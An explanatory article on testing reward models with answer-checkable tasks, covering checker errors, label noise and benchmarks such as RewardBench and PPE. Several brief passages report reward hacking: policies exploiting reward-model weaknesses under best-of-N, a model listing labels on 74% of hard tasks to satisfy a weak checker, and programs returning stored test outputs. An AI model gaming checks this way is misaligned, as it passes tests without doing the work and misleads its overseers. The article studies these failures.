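# Using tasks with checkable answers to judge reward models

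## Why reward models are tested on questions with known answers

A reward model is software that scores a language model's response to a prompt. A high score means that the people the language model should serve would probably think the response is good. Developers use these scores to train chatbots and to choose among a chatbot's draft answers, so errors in the reward model tend to end up in the answers that users get. However, nobody has a list of correct scores to compare the reward model's scores with.

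In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. Traditionally, the designer writes the rule that assigns the reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) explains why this is hard to do well. It is not obvious what formula would capture good behaviour in a household robot, and the survey cites systems that quit a game early to avoid losing points, or piled up intermediate rewards without reaching the goal. In 2011, two research groups independently introduced the alternative of inferring the objective from people's comparisons between behaviours, now called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers usually fit a reward model to the comparisons first, then train the system on the reward model's scores.

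### From comparisons to a score

For language models the raw material is the preference pair: two responses to one prompt, one of which a person chose as better. (In some datasets an automatic check or another language model does the choosing, as Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) note in *RewardBench 2*.) To get from choices to numbers, developers use a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of responses A and B, then

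P(A chosen over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

The probability that a person chooses response A over response B is e raised to A's score, divided by the sum of e raised to each response's score. Equal scores give 50%. A lead of one point gives A about 73%, and a lead of three points about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is log(1 + exp(r(rejected) − r(chosen))). This is about 0.13 when the chosen response leads by two points and about 2.13 when it trails by two, so most of the adjustment comes from pairs the model scores in the wrong order.

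The formula depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding ten points to both leaves the probability unchanged. A score of 4.2 therefore means nothing by itself, and the natural way to test a reward model is to check how it ranks responses to the same prompt. The formula also doesn't represent why voters disagree. If half choose A and half choose B, the best fit gives A and B equal scores, whether the voters were guessing or had firm and opposite tastes.

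A scalar reward model outputs only a number. Developers can also use a general-purpose language model as a generative reward model by prompting it to write out its reasoning before it gives a verdict. The same tests work for both kinds of model.

In training, the language model, called the policy, generates a response and the reward model scores it. An algorithm then adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely, and the process repeats with new responses. Best-of-N selection leaves the policy unchanged. The policy generates N responses to a prompt, say 32, and the user gets the one with the highest score. Both methods favor high-scoring responses, including some that don't deserve their scores. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* that a larger N raises both the chance that one of the responses is correct and the chance that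 one exploits a weakness in the reward model.

### Why human votes make a poor answer key

According to Kaufmann and colleagues, one advantage of RLHF is that developers can evaluate the reward model separately from the policy. Frick and colleagues say the ultimate test of a reward model is whether training with it produces a good language model, but they call this test prohibitively expensive, since it requires training and evaluating a language model for every candidate reward model.

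A reward model's score should track intent, meaning everything that people want from a response, including correctness, helpfulness, tone and a sensible trade-off when these conflict. The obvious way to measure that is to ask people. Frick and colleagues used 16,038 votes by 6,120 people from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors write a prompt, read responses from two anonymous models and vote for one. A visitor may have misread something, judged by length, a confident tone or a tidy layout, or lacked the knowledge to notice that an answer was wrong. Random errors average out over thousands of votes, but a bias that most voters share does not.

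Careful voters disagree too. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 25 independent judgements on each pair of responses to open-ended prompts, which have many acceptable answers and no procedure for settling which is best. The annotators often split. Reward models' scores matched the human ratings less well on responses that were similar in overall quality but divided the annotators. When 13 people choose one response and 12 the other, it isn't clear which one a reward model should score higher, though the weaker match may partly reflect a failure of the reward models. Malik and colleagues mention the subjectivity of preference labels when they explain why they built their own test around right and wrong responses.

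### Borrowing labels from arithmetic

Suppose the prompt asks how many pencils a school has left after it buys 7 boxes of 12 and hands out 59. One response contains only the calculation, 7 × 12 = 84 and 84 − 59 = 25, on a single line. The other opens with a friendly sentence and sets out numbered steps, but it gives 74 for the multiplication and so arrives at 15. A short program, the checker, compares the final number in each response with the known answer, 25, and marks the first response correct and the second incorrect.

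The two responses now form a correctness pair. The checker's verdict serves as the gold label, which evaluators treat as true, and no human votes are involved. The reward model passes on this pair if it scores the bare response higher.

A checker establishes which response is correct, but the test is meant to show whether a reward model's score tracks what people want. Frick and colleagues connect the two through what they describe as a general assumption, that expert humans "would always prefer correct answers over incorrect ones". If that holds, a reward model that scores the wrong answer, 15, above the correct answer, 25, is wrong about people's preferences as well as the arithmetic. Without the assumption, the result shows only an error in arithmetic.

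The assumption only ranks correct responses above incorrect ones. It doesn't rank two correct responses, even if one is patient and the other curt, or two incorrect ones, even if one is off by a digit and the other is gibberish. It also applies only to experts, who can spot the error; a visitor to Chatbot Arena who doesn't check the multiplication might sincerely vote for 15. And "always" means that experts must prefer the correct response even when the incorrect one is better in every other respect, as the friendly one above arguably is. This seems safe enough for a sum about pencils, but it isn't for some kinds of task.

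### What evaluators gain

The most practical reason for the method is that it saves human labor. Established benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, already come with answers and checking programs. Frick and colleagues could therefore release 81,760 responses with correctness labels, about five times the number of their human votes, without anyone judging each one. However, Malik and colleagues point out that when the same questions test both the reward model and the finished chatbot, a correlation between the two sets of results proves less than it seems to.

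The labels are also repeatable, since a checker that compares numbers gives the same verdicts every time, unlike a panel of voters. They need not depend on another model's preferences either. Earlier tests often took their labels from a language model acting as judge, with some checking by hand, so a reward model could do well just by sharing the judge's habits. How far correctness labels avoid this problem depends on the checker. For factual questions, Malik and colleagues still used two language models to judge each response, and kept the label only where both agreed.

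Frick and colleagues describe correctness as a signal "naturally unbiased by response style". This is true of the checker, which uses only the final number. But style and correctness can still be correlated in the resulting pairs, so a reward model can score well by relying on style. Their comparison includes a baseline named NaiveVerbosityModel, which, judging by its name, picks the longer response. It found the correct response in 46% of pairs on average across five benchmarks, close to chance, but in only 31% of pairs on the code benchmark. Picking the shorter response instead would therefore score about 69% on code, ignoring ties. Only one of the fifteen reward models and language-model judges in the same comparison clearly beat that.

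Researchers used final answers as labels before there were benchmarks for reward models. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe and colleagues (2021) trained models to estimate whether a solution to a grade-school mathematics problem was correct. They labelled each sampled solution solely by its final answer, then used the trained verifier to pick the best of many attempts, a method also known as best-of-N. They needed no assumption about preferences because the verifier only had to judge correctness.

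Evaluators needed that assumption once they applied the same sort of label to reward models with a wider target. RewardBench, which Lambert and colleagues published in 2024, covered chat, harder chat prompts, safety and reasoning. Its pairs included mathematics problems and correct programs set against buggy ones. Later that year, Frick and colleagues released a benchmark that took its correctness labels from tests of general knowledge, mathematics, science, coding and instruction-following. Malik and colleagues added factual accuracy and mechanical constraints such as answering without the letter u.

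### How much of real use has an answer to check

Mathematics and code make up a large part of these tests but a small part of what people ask chatbots for. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used language models to sort about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 by topic. Computer programming accounted for 4.2% of messages, mathematical calculation for 3% and data analysis for 0.4%, or 7.6% in total. Tutoring and teaching made up another 10.2%, some of which is surely homework with known answers.

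Newer figures come from OpenAI's Signals data, based on a million consumer messages a month classified with the same instructions. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) goes through the files topic by topic, and Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Data* gives the shares for information-seeking. The last column of the table is a rough judgement and is not part of the data.

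| Topic | July 2024 | September 2026 | Could a checker mark it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance (how-to advice, tutoring, ideas, health) | 26.1% | 28.1% | Seldom, apart from some tutoring |
| Writing and editing | 34.1% | 21.4% | Hardly ever |
| Seeking information | 16.7% | 20.2% | Often, given a reference answer |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% | Seldom |
| Programming, mathematics and data analysis | 13.5% | 4.6% | Often, given tests or a known answer |

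About 25% of requests in September 2026 were checkable if we count everything in the information and technical rows. That count is generous, because the information row includes shopping questions and recipes, and Chatterji and colleagues found that among work-related technical messages, requests for information or advice were as common as requests for output such as code. But the count also leaves out any tutoring requests that have fixed answers.

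Jiang and colleagues found a similar split using a different method. They had GPT-4o sort short English queries from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, by whether a query allows one valid response or several. About a quarter were closed-ended (8,817, against 26,070 open-ended). The agreement is partly luck, since the samples and definitions differ. The topic shares are also uncertain. Search Engine Journal notes that information-seeking has an 18.3% share in Signals for June 2025, but 24% in the earlier paper by the middle of that year.

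All of this describes consumer chat, where answers are probably harder to check than in other uses of these models. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) excludes enterprise accounts and the company's coding agent, Codex, and carries a warning that it likely underrepresents technical use. Anthropic (2026) reports that tasks associated with computer and mathematical occupations made up 35% of conversations on Claude.ai, its consumer product, in data up to February 2026, and that coding work was moving from Claude.ai to its interface for developers. Correctness pairs might cover most of what a reward model has to judge if it is used only to train a coding agent, but they leave out roughly three in four requests to a general chatbot.

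Whether a high score on correctness pairs is good news therefore depends on two questions. The first is whether the reward model recognises correct answers or something that happens to accompany them, as brevity does in the code pairs. The second is whether recognising correct answers predicts how well a reward model tracks intent, including in the emails, workout plans and advice for which no checker exists.

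## How correct answers become labels, and how the labels go wrong

Both questions depend on the labels being correct, but the labels are sometimes wrong. A checker can accept an incorrect response (a false acceptance) or reject a correct one (a false rejection). *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of such errors and concludes that which kind is more common depends mostly on what the checker tests and who built it. Programs that match answers mostly make false rejections, while language models acting as judges mostly make false acceptances.

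### Mathematics

To mark a mathematics response, a checker first extracts the final answer, which the model is usually prompted to put in a box. It then normalises the answer by removing anything that doesn't affect its meaning, such as spaces or a dollar sign, and tests whether the result is equivalent to the reference answer in the dataset. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a two-stage version of this test, used for the open reasoning model Skywork-OR1. The program accepts the answer if its text matches the reference, and otherwise tests whether the two are mathematically equal. If a response to the pencil problem ends in a box containing 25.0, the text doesn't match 25, but an equality test accepts it.

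Checkers still reject many correct answers. One problem in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) asks for the probability that exactly four of seven islands have treasure, when each has it with probability 1/5. The reference answer is 448/15625. The model gave the same number as a decimal, 0.028672, and the checker rejected it because it wasn't written as a fraction. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, give the examples of 90° against 0.5π and 180 minutes against 3 hours. They ran three popular checkers on answers from a strong open model. Over 99% of the accepted answers were correct, but the checkers rejected about 14% of correct answers on average, and over 40% on a set of general science questions. The problem was worse with stronger models, because only they solve the complicated problems whose correct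 answers the checkers fail to recognize.

Many of these rejections have little to do with difficult mathematics. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote reference answers in ways that cannot change their value and gave the rewrites to four checkers, so any rejection was an error and nobody had to judge it. The best checker accepted 95.2% of the rewrites and the worst 53.8%. Two of the four were the same software library with different settings, and they disagreed on half of the rewrites. Under the library's default settings, 93% of the false rejections came from spaces and punctuation, such as a full stop after the answer. Real responses don't contain these variations at the same rates as the rewrites, so Xin's figures are a better guide to where checkers fail than to how often they fail.

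Xin also found that a rounding tolerance caused false acceptances. One checker treats two numbers as equal if they differ by no more than one part in 10,000. It rejects 1,001 when the correct answer is 1,000 but accepts 10,001 when the correct answer is 10,000. When the correct answer was 10,000 or larger, it accepted every off-by-one answer it managed to process.

Evaluators who build correctness pairs draw the "incorrect" half from responses the checker rejected, so they need to know what share of those rejects are correct. That share can be much larger than the share of correct answers the checker rejects. Suppose a checker never accepts a wrong answer but rejects 14% of right ones. If a model solves 40 of 100 problems, the rejects are 60 wrong answers and about 6 right ones, so 9% of them are correct. If it solves 80, the rejects are 20 wrong answers and about 11 right, so 36% are correct.

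*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) found a share of that size in practice. The researchers took 226,000 responses that a common checker had rejected and had two language models mark them again. Both models marked 38.5% of the responses correct, and when the researchers reviewed 200 of these by hand, they found one mistake. The checker most often rejected correct responses because their answers were written partly in words. A pair built from one of these responses contains two correct responses, one of which is labeled "incorrect" because of its wording.

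A wrong reference answer does more damage, because the checker may then reject the true answer and accept a response that makes the same mistake as the reference. Wrong reference answers are surprisingly common in hard datasets. FrontierMath is a set of several hundred problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. Its maker, the research organisation Epoch AI, avoids most formatting trouble by requiring each answer as a Python object of a stated type. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The update of 12 June addressed errors in 42% of problems, correcting 135 and removing 12, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

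Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, found similar problems in physics. They examined 99 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, another very hard set, and found 16 reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible. Other questions had more than one defensible answer. One, about metal fatigue, requires assuming a maximum number of loading cycles. The reference answer assumes ten million, but one million is equally standard, so a checker marks a physicist who chose the smaller number as wrong.

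### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A bad derivation can also end in a correct final answer, as examples in *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) show. One problem asks for m + n, and a model with the wrong values for m and n still gets the right total, because 9 + 20 and 7 + 22 both make 29. In another solution, the model's equation gives x = −827, but the next line states the correct answer, x = 73. In the simplest case, the model guesses. A model that knows half the answers on a four-option test and guesses the rest will get 62.5% right on average, and a fifth of its right answers will be guesses.

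Yeadon and colleagues left out multiple-choice questions to reduce guessing. They had three frontier models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) write numbered solutions to 79 of the physics questions. Physicists read 174 of the 237 solutions and looked for the first false step. Two language models debated all of them, and the lead author settled the differences. Of the 154 solutions with the right final answer, 24 (16%) contained a false step. This count includes false claims that the conclusion didn't depend on, so the share of solutions with a broken argument is presumably smaller.

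*Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) reported much worse results. A language model acting as critic judged that the reasoning supported the answer in only 12 of 195 solutions with the right answer. The two audits used different tasks, solvers and standards of proof, so their results shouldn't be averaged. Judging reasoning is also less reliable than judging answers, which helps explain why evaluators stick to final answers. In the physics audit, the physicists and the language models agreed on whether the final answer was correct for 95.6% of the solutions both had marked, but they agreed on whether the reasoning contained an error for only 79.3%.

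Whether a lucky answer counts as a labelling error depends on what the label means. If "correct" refers to the final answer, the label is fine, but if it is meant to cover the reasoning, Gupta and Joshi point out, the checker has made a false acceptance. The ambiguity matters because a reward model reads the whole response. Suppose one response to the pencil problem multiplies 7 by 12 and subtracts 59, but slips on the last digit and gives 26. Another adds 7 and 12, subtracts 59 to get −40, and then gives 25 as its answer. A reward model could defensibly score the first response higher, and many teachers would agree, but the test counts that choice as an error.

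### Code

For code, the checker runs the program on a set of inputs and compares its outputs with the expected ones. A faulty program can pass if the tests miss the inputs on which it fails. For example, a program meant to return the largest number in a list might start its search from zero. It correctly returns 8 for the list 3, 8, 5, but returns 0 instead of −2 for the list −4, −2. The checker will label this program correct if the tests don't include a list with only negative numbers.

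Benchmarks built from real software do the same thing on a larger scale. SWE-bench takes bug reports from public Python projects and asks a model to write a fix. The checker then applies the fix and runs two groups of tests (Brand and Denain, 2025, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*). The first group failed because of the bug and should now pass. The second passed before the fix and should still pass, which guards against repairs that break something else.

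Weak tests let wrong programs through. In 2023, the EvalPlus project expanded the tests of HumanEval, a standard set of short Python exercises, by a factor of 80. Gupta and Joshi report that measured pass rates fell by up to 19–29%, and that about 11% of HumanEval's own reference solutions were faulty. Longer test suites can also reject correct programs. On a similar set called MBPP, only about half of the programs that passed the original tests but failed an extended suite were actually wrong. Programs can also pass tests without doing the task, for example by returning stored outputs for the test inputs.

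Tests that are too strict mark correct programs as wrong. For each problem, SWE-bench uses tests that came with one particular fix and were written to confirm it, so they may require a detail that the bug report never mentions. In 2024, OpenAI had engineers screen the problems for this, and the 500 that passed became SWE-bench Verified. In June 2025, Brand and Denain estimated that 5–10% of these were still flawed.

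The 2026 estimate in OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* was much higher. OpenAI picked 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. At least 59.4% of the 138 had tests that reject correct solutions. These were the problems that models found hardest, so the rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But even if the other 362 problems were flawless, about 16% of the 500 would have faulty tests.

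OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement and later audited it too. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer review. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 tasks broken (27.4%), and software engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. Some tests enforced details that the prompt left out, while others checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass. Engineers named weak tests as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agents.

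Frontier models had by then reached a pass rate of 80.3% on these tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, passes on sound tasks can account for at most 70 of those points, so models must have passed about one task in ten that OpenAI judged broken. An evaluator who used those passes to build correctness pairs would be labelling some incomplete fixes as correct. (Maintainers also turn down code that passes perfectly good tests, but that isn't a fault in the label.)

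### Factual questions

The reference answer to a factual question is usually a name, a date or a number, but the response is prose, so matching text works badly. Evaluators instead have a language model grade the response, given the question and the reference answer. The grader for *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a benchmark of short factual questions, labels each response correct, incorrect or not attempted. If the question asks when the Eiffel Tower opened and the reference answer is 1889, a response that mentions the World's Fair of 1889 is correct and "I don't know" is not attempted. "Some time in the 1880s" and "probably 1889, though I have also seen 1887" are harder to classify.

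To find such cases, SimpleQA Verified had the grader mark each response ten times, at a setting that makes its output more random, and looked for responses whose verdict kept changing. It then revised the grader's instructions. *KoSimpleQA* (2025), a Korean benchmark of the same type, lists numeric ranges and hedged answers among the known weak points of the original instructions. It also reports that the grader chose "not attempted" too often when a response gave a name instead of a date, turned into gibberish, or gave a made-up excuse for not knowing. A pair has only two labels, so whoever builds the pairs has to decide what to do with responses graded "not attempted".

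Sometimes a label is wrong because the question is incomplete. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), some prompts left out information, and models replied by asking for it, for instance which team the user meant. The rubric classed such replies as "abstained", but raters had marked many of them "incorrect". Two raters had both marked part of the data, and both had made this mistake on all 19 such replies in it, so their agreement looked excellent. The researchers reviewed 468 replies and relabelled 247.

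Correct answers can also change. For the question "Who holds the marathon world record?", the reference answer becomes wrong when someone else breaks the record. Until the reference answer is updated, the checker will reject up-to-date responses and accept outdated ones, so a pair with one of each will have its labels swapped.

Requiring two graders to agree removes some of these errors, but it also shrinks the dataset. Malik and colleagues discarded about 30% of their factual items because two language models disagreed. Requiring agreement can't remove errors that both graders make, and language models make many of the same errors. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine frontier models acting as judges were worth about two independent votes.

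### Instructions with mechanical constraints

If the instruction is to write a sentence about the sea without the letter u, the checker is a line or two of code that converts the response to lower case and searches for a "u". "Waves roll in all night" passes. The search doesn't make mistakes, so errors come from differences between what the instruction asks for and what the code checks. A response that starts with "Sure, here it is" fails on its first word, even if the sentence that follows is fine. An empty response passes, and so does a sentence about trains if it has no "u". If the instruction sets a word limit, someone has to decide whether "well-known" is one word or two.

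The gap can get large when training rewards models for exploiting it. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic benchmark that asks for a general rule, but its checker tests only whether the answer gives the right labels for the listed cases. After training against this checker, one model listed the labels on up to 74% of the hard tasks instead of finding a rule.

### Language models as checkers

Models now mark factual answers and, increasingly, mathematics, so evaluators need to know how often the models' verdicts are right. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 1,000 questions from general, logical and mathematical reasoning, each with one correct and one incorrect response. At least two people marked every response, and a third resolved disagreements. The checker is given the question, the reference answer and one response, and judges whether the response is correct.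 A harder version has 1,000 responses on which five good models' verdicts had split three to two. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts.

| Checker | Numbers | Expressions | Multiple choice | Text | Average | Hard version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify (rules) | 83.6 | 72.0 | 19.4 | 8.6 | 45.9 | 32.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 65.8 | 63.6 | 56.8 | 57.6 | 61.0 | 33.9 |
| GPT-4o | 94.8 | 90.2 | 96.8 | 90.8 | 93.2 | 72.6 |
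| Qwen3-32B | 97.6 | 94.0 | 99.0 | 92.6 | 95.8 | 71.8 |

Math-Verify, the rule-based checker, scored 8.6% on text answers, where rejecting every response would have scored 50% because half are incorrect. It was built for mathematics and probably returned no verdict on most text answers, with each missing verdict counted as an error. The results on the hard version look better than they are. People had marked 709 of its 1,000 responses incorrect, so rejecting everything would score 70.9%, and GPT-4o beat that by less than two points. Typical mistakes were rejecting a list because its items were in a different order from the reference, and rejecting an expression because it wasn't simplified.

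The good models are accurate partly because they see the reference answer. Without it, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 95.8% to 78.9%. Yan and colleagues also gave six reward models pairs of responses from the ordinary version, without the reference answers, and the models picked the correct response 62–78% of the time. The best argument for using a model as a checker is that, when it has the reference answer, it can mark responses far more accurately than the reward models that evaluators want to test.

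But the 93–96% figure doesn't hold for every language model or every kind of response. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* compared two checkers on one model's responses to 500 mathematics problems. The rule-based checker wrongly rejected 52 responses and wrongly accepted none. The language model checker wrongly rejected 81 and wrongly accepted 168, so it was wrong about half the time. In one case it accepted a response whose answer box was empty. According to Gupta and Joshi, Llama-3-70B accepted responses that contained only a single symbol or a stock opening phrase 80.6% of the time on average, and GPT-4o accepted them 14.6% of the time.

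### What wrong labels do to a score

A reward model's score on correctness pairs is its pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which it scores the gold-labelled response higher. Let a be the share of pairs that it really ranks correctly, and let e be the share of pairs whose labels are swapped. If the swaps have nothing to do with the reward model's own errors, then

observed accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

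The first term covers pairs where the reward model and the label are both right, and the second covers pairs where both are wrong and agree by accident. With a = 90% and e = 10%, this gives 0.81 + 0.01, or 82%. A perfect reward model would score 90%, and one that guesses would still score 50%.

We can also write the formula as

observed accuracy − 50% = (1 − 2e)(a − 50%)

With 10% of labels swapped, every reward model's lead over chance shrinks by a fifth. The models' ranking stays the same, apart from sampling error, but a real difference of four points shrinks to 3.2, so evaluators need roughly 50% more pairs to detect it equally reliably. Anyone who knows the share of swapped labels can recover the true accuracy. For example, a measured accuracy of 82% implies a true accuracy of (82% − 10%) / 0.8 = 90%.

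Pairs that contain two correct responses fit into the same formula. A reward model with no other reason to prefer either response will match the label half the time, so each of these pairs counts as half a swap. If 38.5% of the "incorrect" responses were correct, as Xu and colleagues found among the rejected responses they examined, e would be about 19%, and a reward model with a true accuracy of 90% would score about 75%. That is a bad case, because their dataset includes many answers that are hard to match. A benchmark restricted to whole-number answers should have far fewer mislabeled responses.

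Label errors matter more as reward models improve. If a reward model ranks 98% of pairs correctly but 3% of the labels are swapped, it will score about 95%, and 60% of its apparent mistakes will be label errors. Image recognition already has this problem. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined a sample of 598 images from the difficult ImageNet-Hard benchmark. For the five most accurate models, 31–37% of the apparent errors were on images that two AI judges considered mislabelled. When the researchers also accepted the judges' corrected labels, the best model's accuracy rose from 42.5% to 53.0%.

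All of this assumes that swapped labels and reward model errors are independent. Without that assumption, let c be the share of pairs in which the label and the reward model are both wrong. Then

observed accuracy = a − e + 2c

If a reward model's true accuracy is 90% and 10% of the labels are swapped, its observed score can be anything from 80% to 100%, depending on how many of its errors fall on pairs with swapped labels. Suppose the swapped labels all favour the longer response. A reward model that misranks only those pairs, because it favours long responses, scores 100%, while one that ranks every pair correctly scores 90%. The worse model therefore ranks higher, and adding more pairs of the same kind would only make evaluators more confident in the mistake.

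*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found label errors of this type in the chat part of RewardBench. The builders made the labels there without a checker, by taking two chatbots with very different win rates, labelling the stronger chatbot's response as better, and checking the ranking by hand. One prompt is a request to correct a faulty transcript. The response labelled as worse is a clean rewrite, and the one labelled as better is a long explanation that introduces new errors.

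Checkers are less exposed to this because most of them ignore length and tone, but their errors still correlate with style. A rule-based checker rejects correct answers that contain words or stray punctuation, so it disproportionately labels responses with unusual formatting "incorrect". A reward model that gives such responses lower scores then gains points from the checker's mistakes. Language-model graders grade hedged answers inconsistently, and if they reject too many, they give an advantage to reward models that favour a confident tone.

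Auditing a sample of pairs can reveal some of these errors. If 10% of the labels turn out to be swapped, a reward model whose errors are independent of the swaps can't score much above 90%, however good it is. A model that scores 95% must be agreeing with the wrong label on many of the swapped pairs.

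## How labelled answers are turned into a reward model's score

Even when every label is right, a reward model's score depends on which responses evaluators compare and how they count the results. In 2024, reward models scored above 95% on one set of solutions to competition mathematics problems, but most scored about 30% or lower on another set of solutions to problems from the same collection.

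### Who wrote the responses

The original RewardBench has 447 mathematics pairs, according to *RM-OPD* (2026), a paper on training generative reward models. *AceMath* (2024), a report on language models for mathematics, says that a person wrote the correct solution in each pair and GPT-4 wrote the incorrect one. The human solutions are typically shorter and less detailed, and *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) says they consistently have fewer steps. A reward model that gives shorter solutions higher scores could therefore pass most of these pairs without checking the mathematics, which may partly explain the scores above 95%.

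Kim and colleagues (2024) built RewardMATH to remove this clue. GPT-4 rewrote each correct solution, so a machine wrote every candidate. Each of the 483 problems also has nine incorrect solutions, drawn from a pool of 14 models, according to *Confidence as a Reward* (2025). The reward model passes a problem only if it scores the correct solution above all nine incorrect ones. Most reward models got about 30% or less on this set.

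It's tempting to treat the whole drop as the effect of style, but the format changed as well. Guessing gets 50% on RewardBench's pairs and only 10% on RewardMATH. Suppose each prompt has one correct response and m incorrect ones. Let P be the pairwise accuracy, and let L be the share of prompts on which the correct response comes top. A reward model fails a prompt if it misranks at least one of the m pairs, and it can misrank at most m of them. It follows that

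1 − m(1 − P) ≤ L ≤ P

With m = 9 incorrect solutions and L = 30%, the pairwise accuracy P could be anywhere from 30% to about 92%. So a reward model whose score fell from 95% to 30% might have lost anywhere from about 3 to 65 points of pairwise accuracy. A cleaner comparison would score the correct solution against one of the nine incorrect ones, picked at random, as *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* did when it tested language models as judges.

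RewardMATH also leaves some stylistic clues to which solutions are correct. GPT-4 rewrote all the correct solutions, while 14 models produced the incorrect ones, so a reward model could still score higher by favouring GPT-4's style.

### Thirty-two attempts by one model

A more thorough solution is to have the same model write both responses. Frick and colleagues did this in their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). They took up to 500 prompts from each of five existing benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), MATH, GPQA (graduate-level science), MBPP-Plus (short programs) and IFEval (mechanically checkable instructions). Four fairly small models, including Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini, each answered its prompts 32 times, and the benchmarks' own checkers marked the answers. Each correctness pair contains two attempts by the same model at the same prompt.

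The model made the errors in these pairs on its own. The builders of some earlier benchmarks made the incorrect response by inserting errors into a good one, and Frick and colleagues object that planted errors may not look like natural ones. Malik and colleagues later found some support for this while building RewardBench 2. They compared incorrect factual responses from ordinary sampling with ones from models instructed to insert subtle mistakes, and reward models did worse on the ordinary errors.

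Frick and colleagues then dropped prompts whose 32 responses were all correct or all incorrect, because these can't provide a pair of one correct and one incorrect response. With some exceptions, they also dropped prompts on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of responses were correct, so most of the remaining prompts have between 4 and 28 correct responses out of 32. The lower limit is needed because a model that gets a multiple-choice question right once or twice in 32 attempts has probably guessed. The upper limit removes easy prompts.

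As a side effect, the prompts are moderately difficult for the models that answered them, which were small models from 2024. A stronger policy would make different mistakes, probably less obvious ones, so a reward model's score on PPE might not reflect how well it judges that policy's answers.

After a final round of sampling, 2,555 prompts remained. Frick and colleagues drew five correctness pairs from each, or about 12,800 in total. The table shows some of their 2024 results, given as the percentage of pairs in which the reward model or judge preferred the correct response.

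| Reward model or judge | MMLU-Pro | MATH | GPQA | MBPP-Plus | IFEval | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 77 | 79 | 59 | 68 | 62 | 69 |
| Claude 3.5, Arena-Hard prompt | 81 | 86 | 63 | 54 | 58 | 68 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 62 | 68 | 55 | 74 | 62 | 64 |
| Claude 3.5, Alpaca prompt | 66 | 63 | 56 | 52 | 57 | 59 |
| NaiveVerbosityModel (length only) | 48 | 50 | 48 | 31 | 52 | 46 |

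The best mean was 69%. On GPQA, no reward model or judge scored above 63%, and most were within seven points of guessing. This isn't surprising, because someone who can't answer a graduate physics question will struggle to tell which of two answers is right.

The two Claude rows come from the same language model with different judging instructions. Changing the instructions lowered its score by 23 points on MATH and by nine points on average, so a generative reward model's score depends on both the model and its prompt.

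### Counting pairs and picking winners

If a prompt has c correct responses and w incorrect ones, it has c × w correctness pairs. With r for the reward model's score,

pairwise accuracy = (number of pairs with r(correct) > r(incorrect)) / (c × w)

Suppose a reward model scores four responses to one problem. The two correct responses score 2.1 and 0.4, and the two incorrect ones score 1.5 and −0.3. Pairing each correct response with each incorrect one gives four pairs. The model ranks three of them correctly, and its only mistake is to put 1.5 above 0.4. Its pairwise accuracy is therefore 75%, and its highest-scoring response is correct.

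If a third incorrect response is added and scores 2.5, it outscores both correct responses. The reward model still ranks three pairs correctly, but there are now six pairs, so pairwise accuracy falls to 50%. The top pick is also now incorrect.

The top pick matters because best-of-N selection keeps only that response. Frick and colleagues measure it with a best-of-K curve, where K is the same quantity as N. They draw K responses at random from the 32, let the reward model choose its favourite, and record whether the checker marked that one correct. In symbols, the height of the curve at K is

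E[g(the response in S with the highest r)]

Here S is the random draw of K responses, g is 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one, and E is the average over draws. They also plot a ceiling for comparison, which is the share of draws that contain at least one correct response. The curves for the two small examples follow.

| K | Four responses: pick is correct | Ceiling | Five responses: pick is correct | Ceiling |
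|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 67% | 83% | 40% | 70% |
| 3 | 75% | 100% | 30% | 90% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 20% | 100% |
| 5 | – | – | 0% | 100% |

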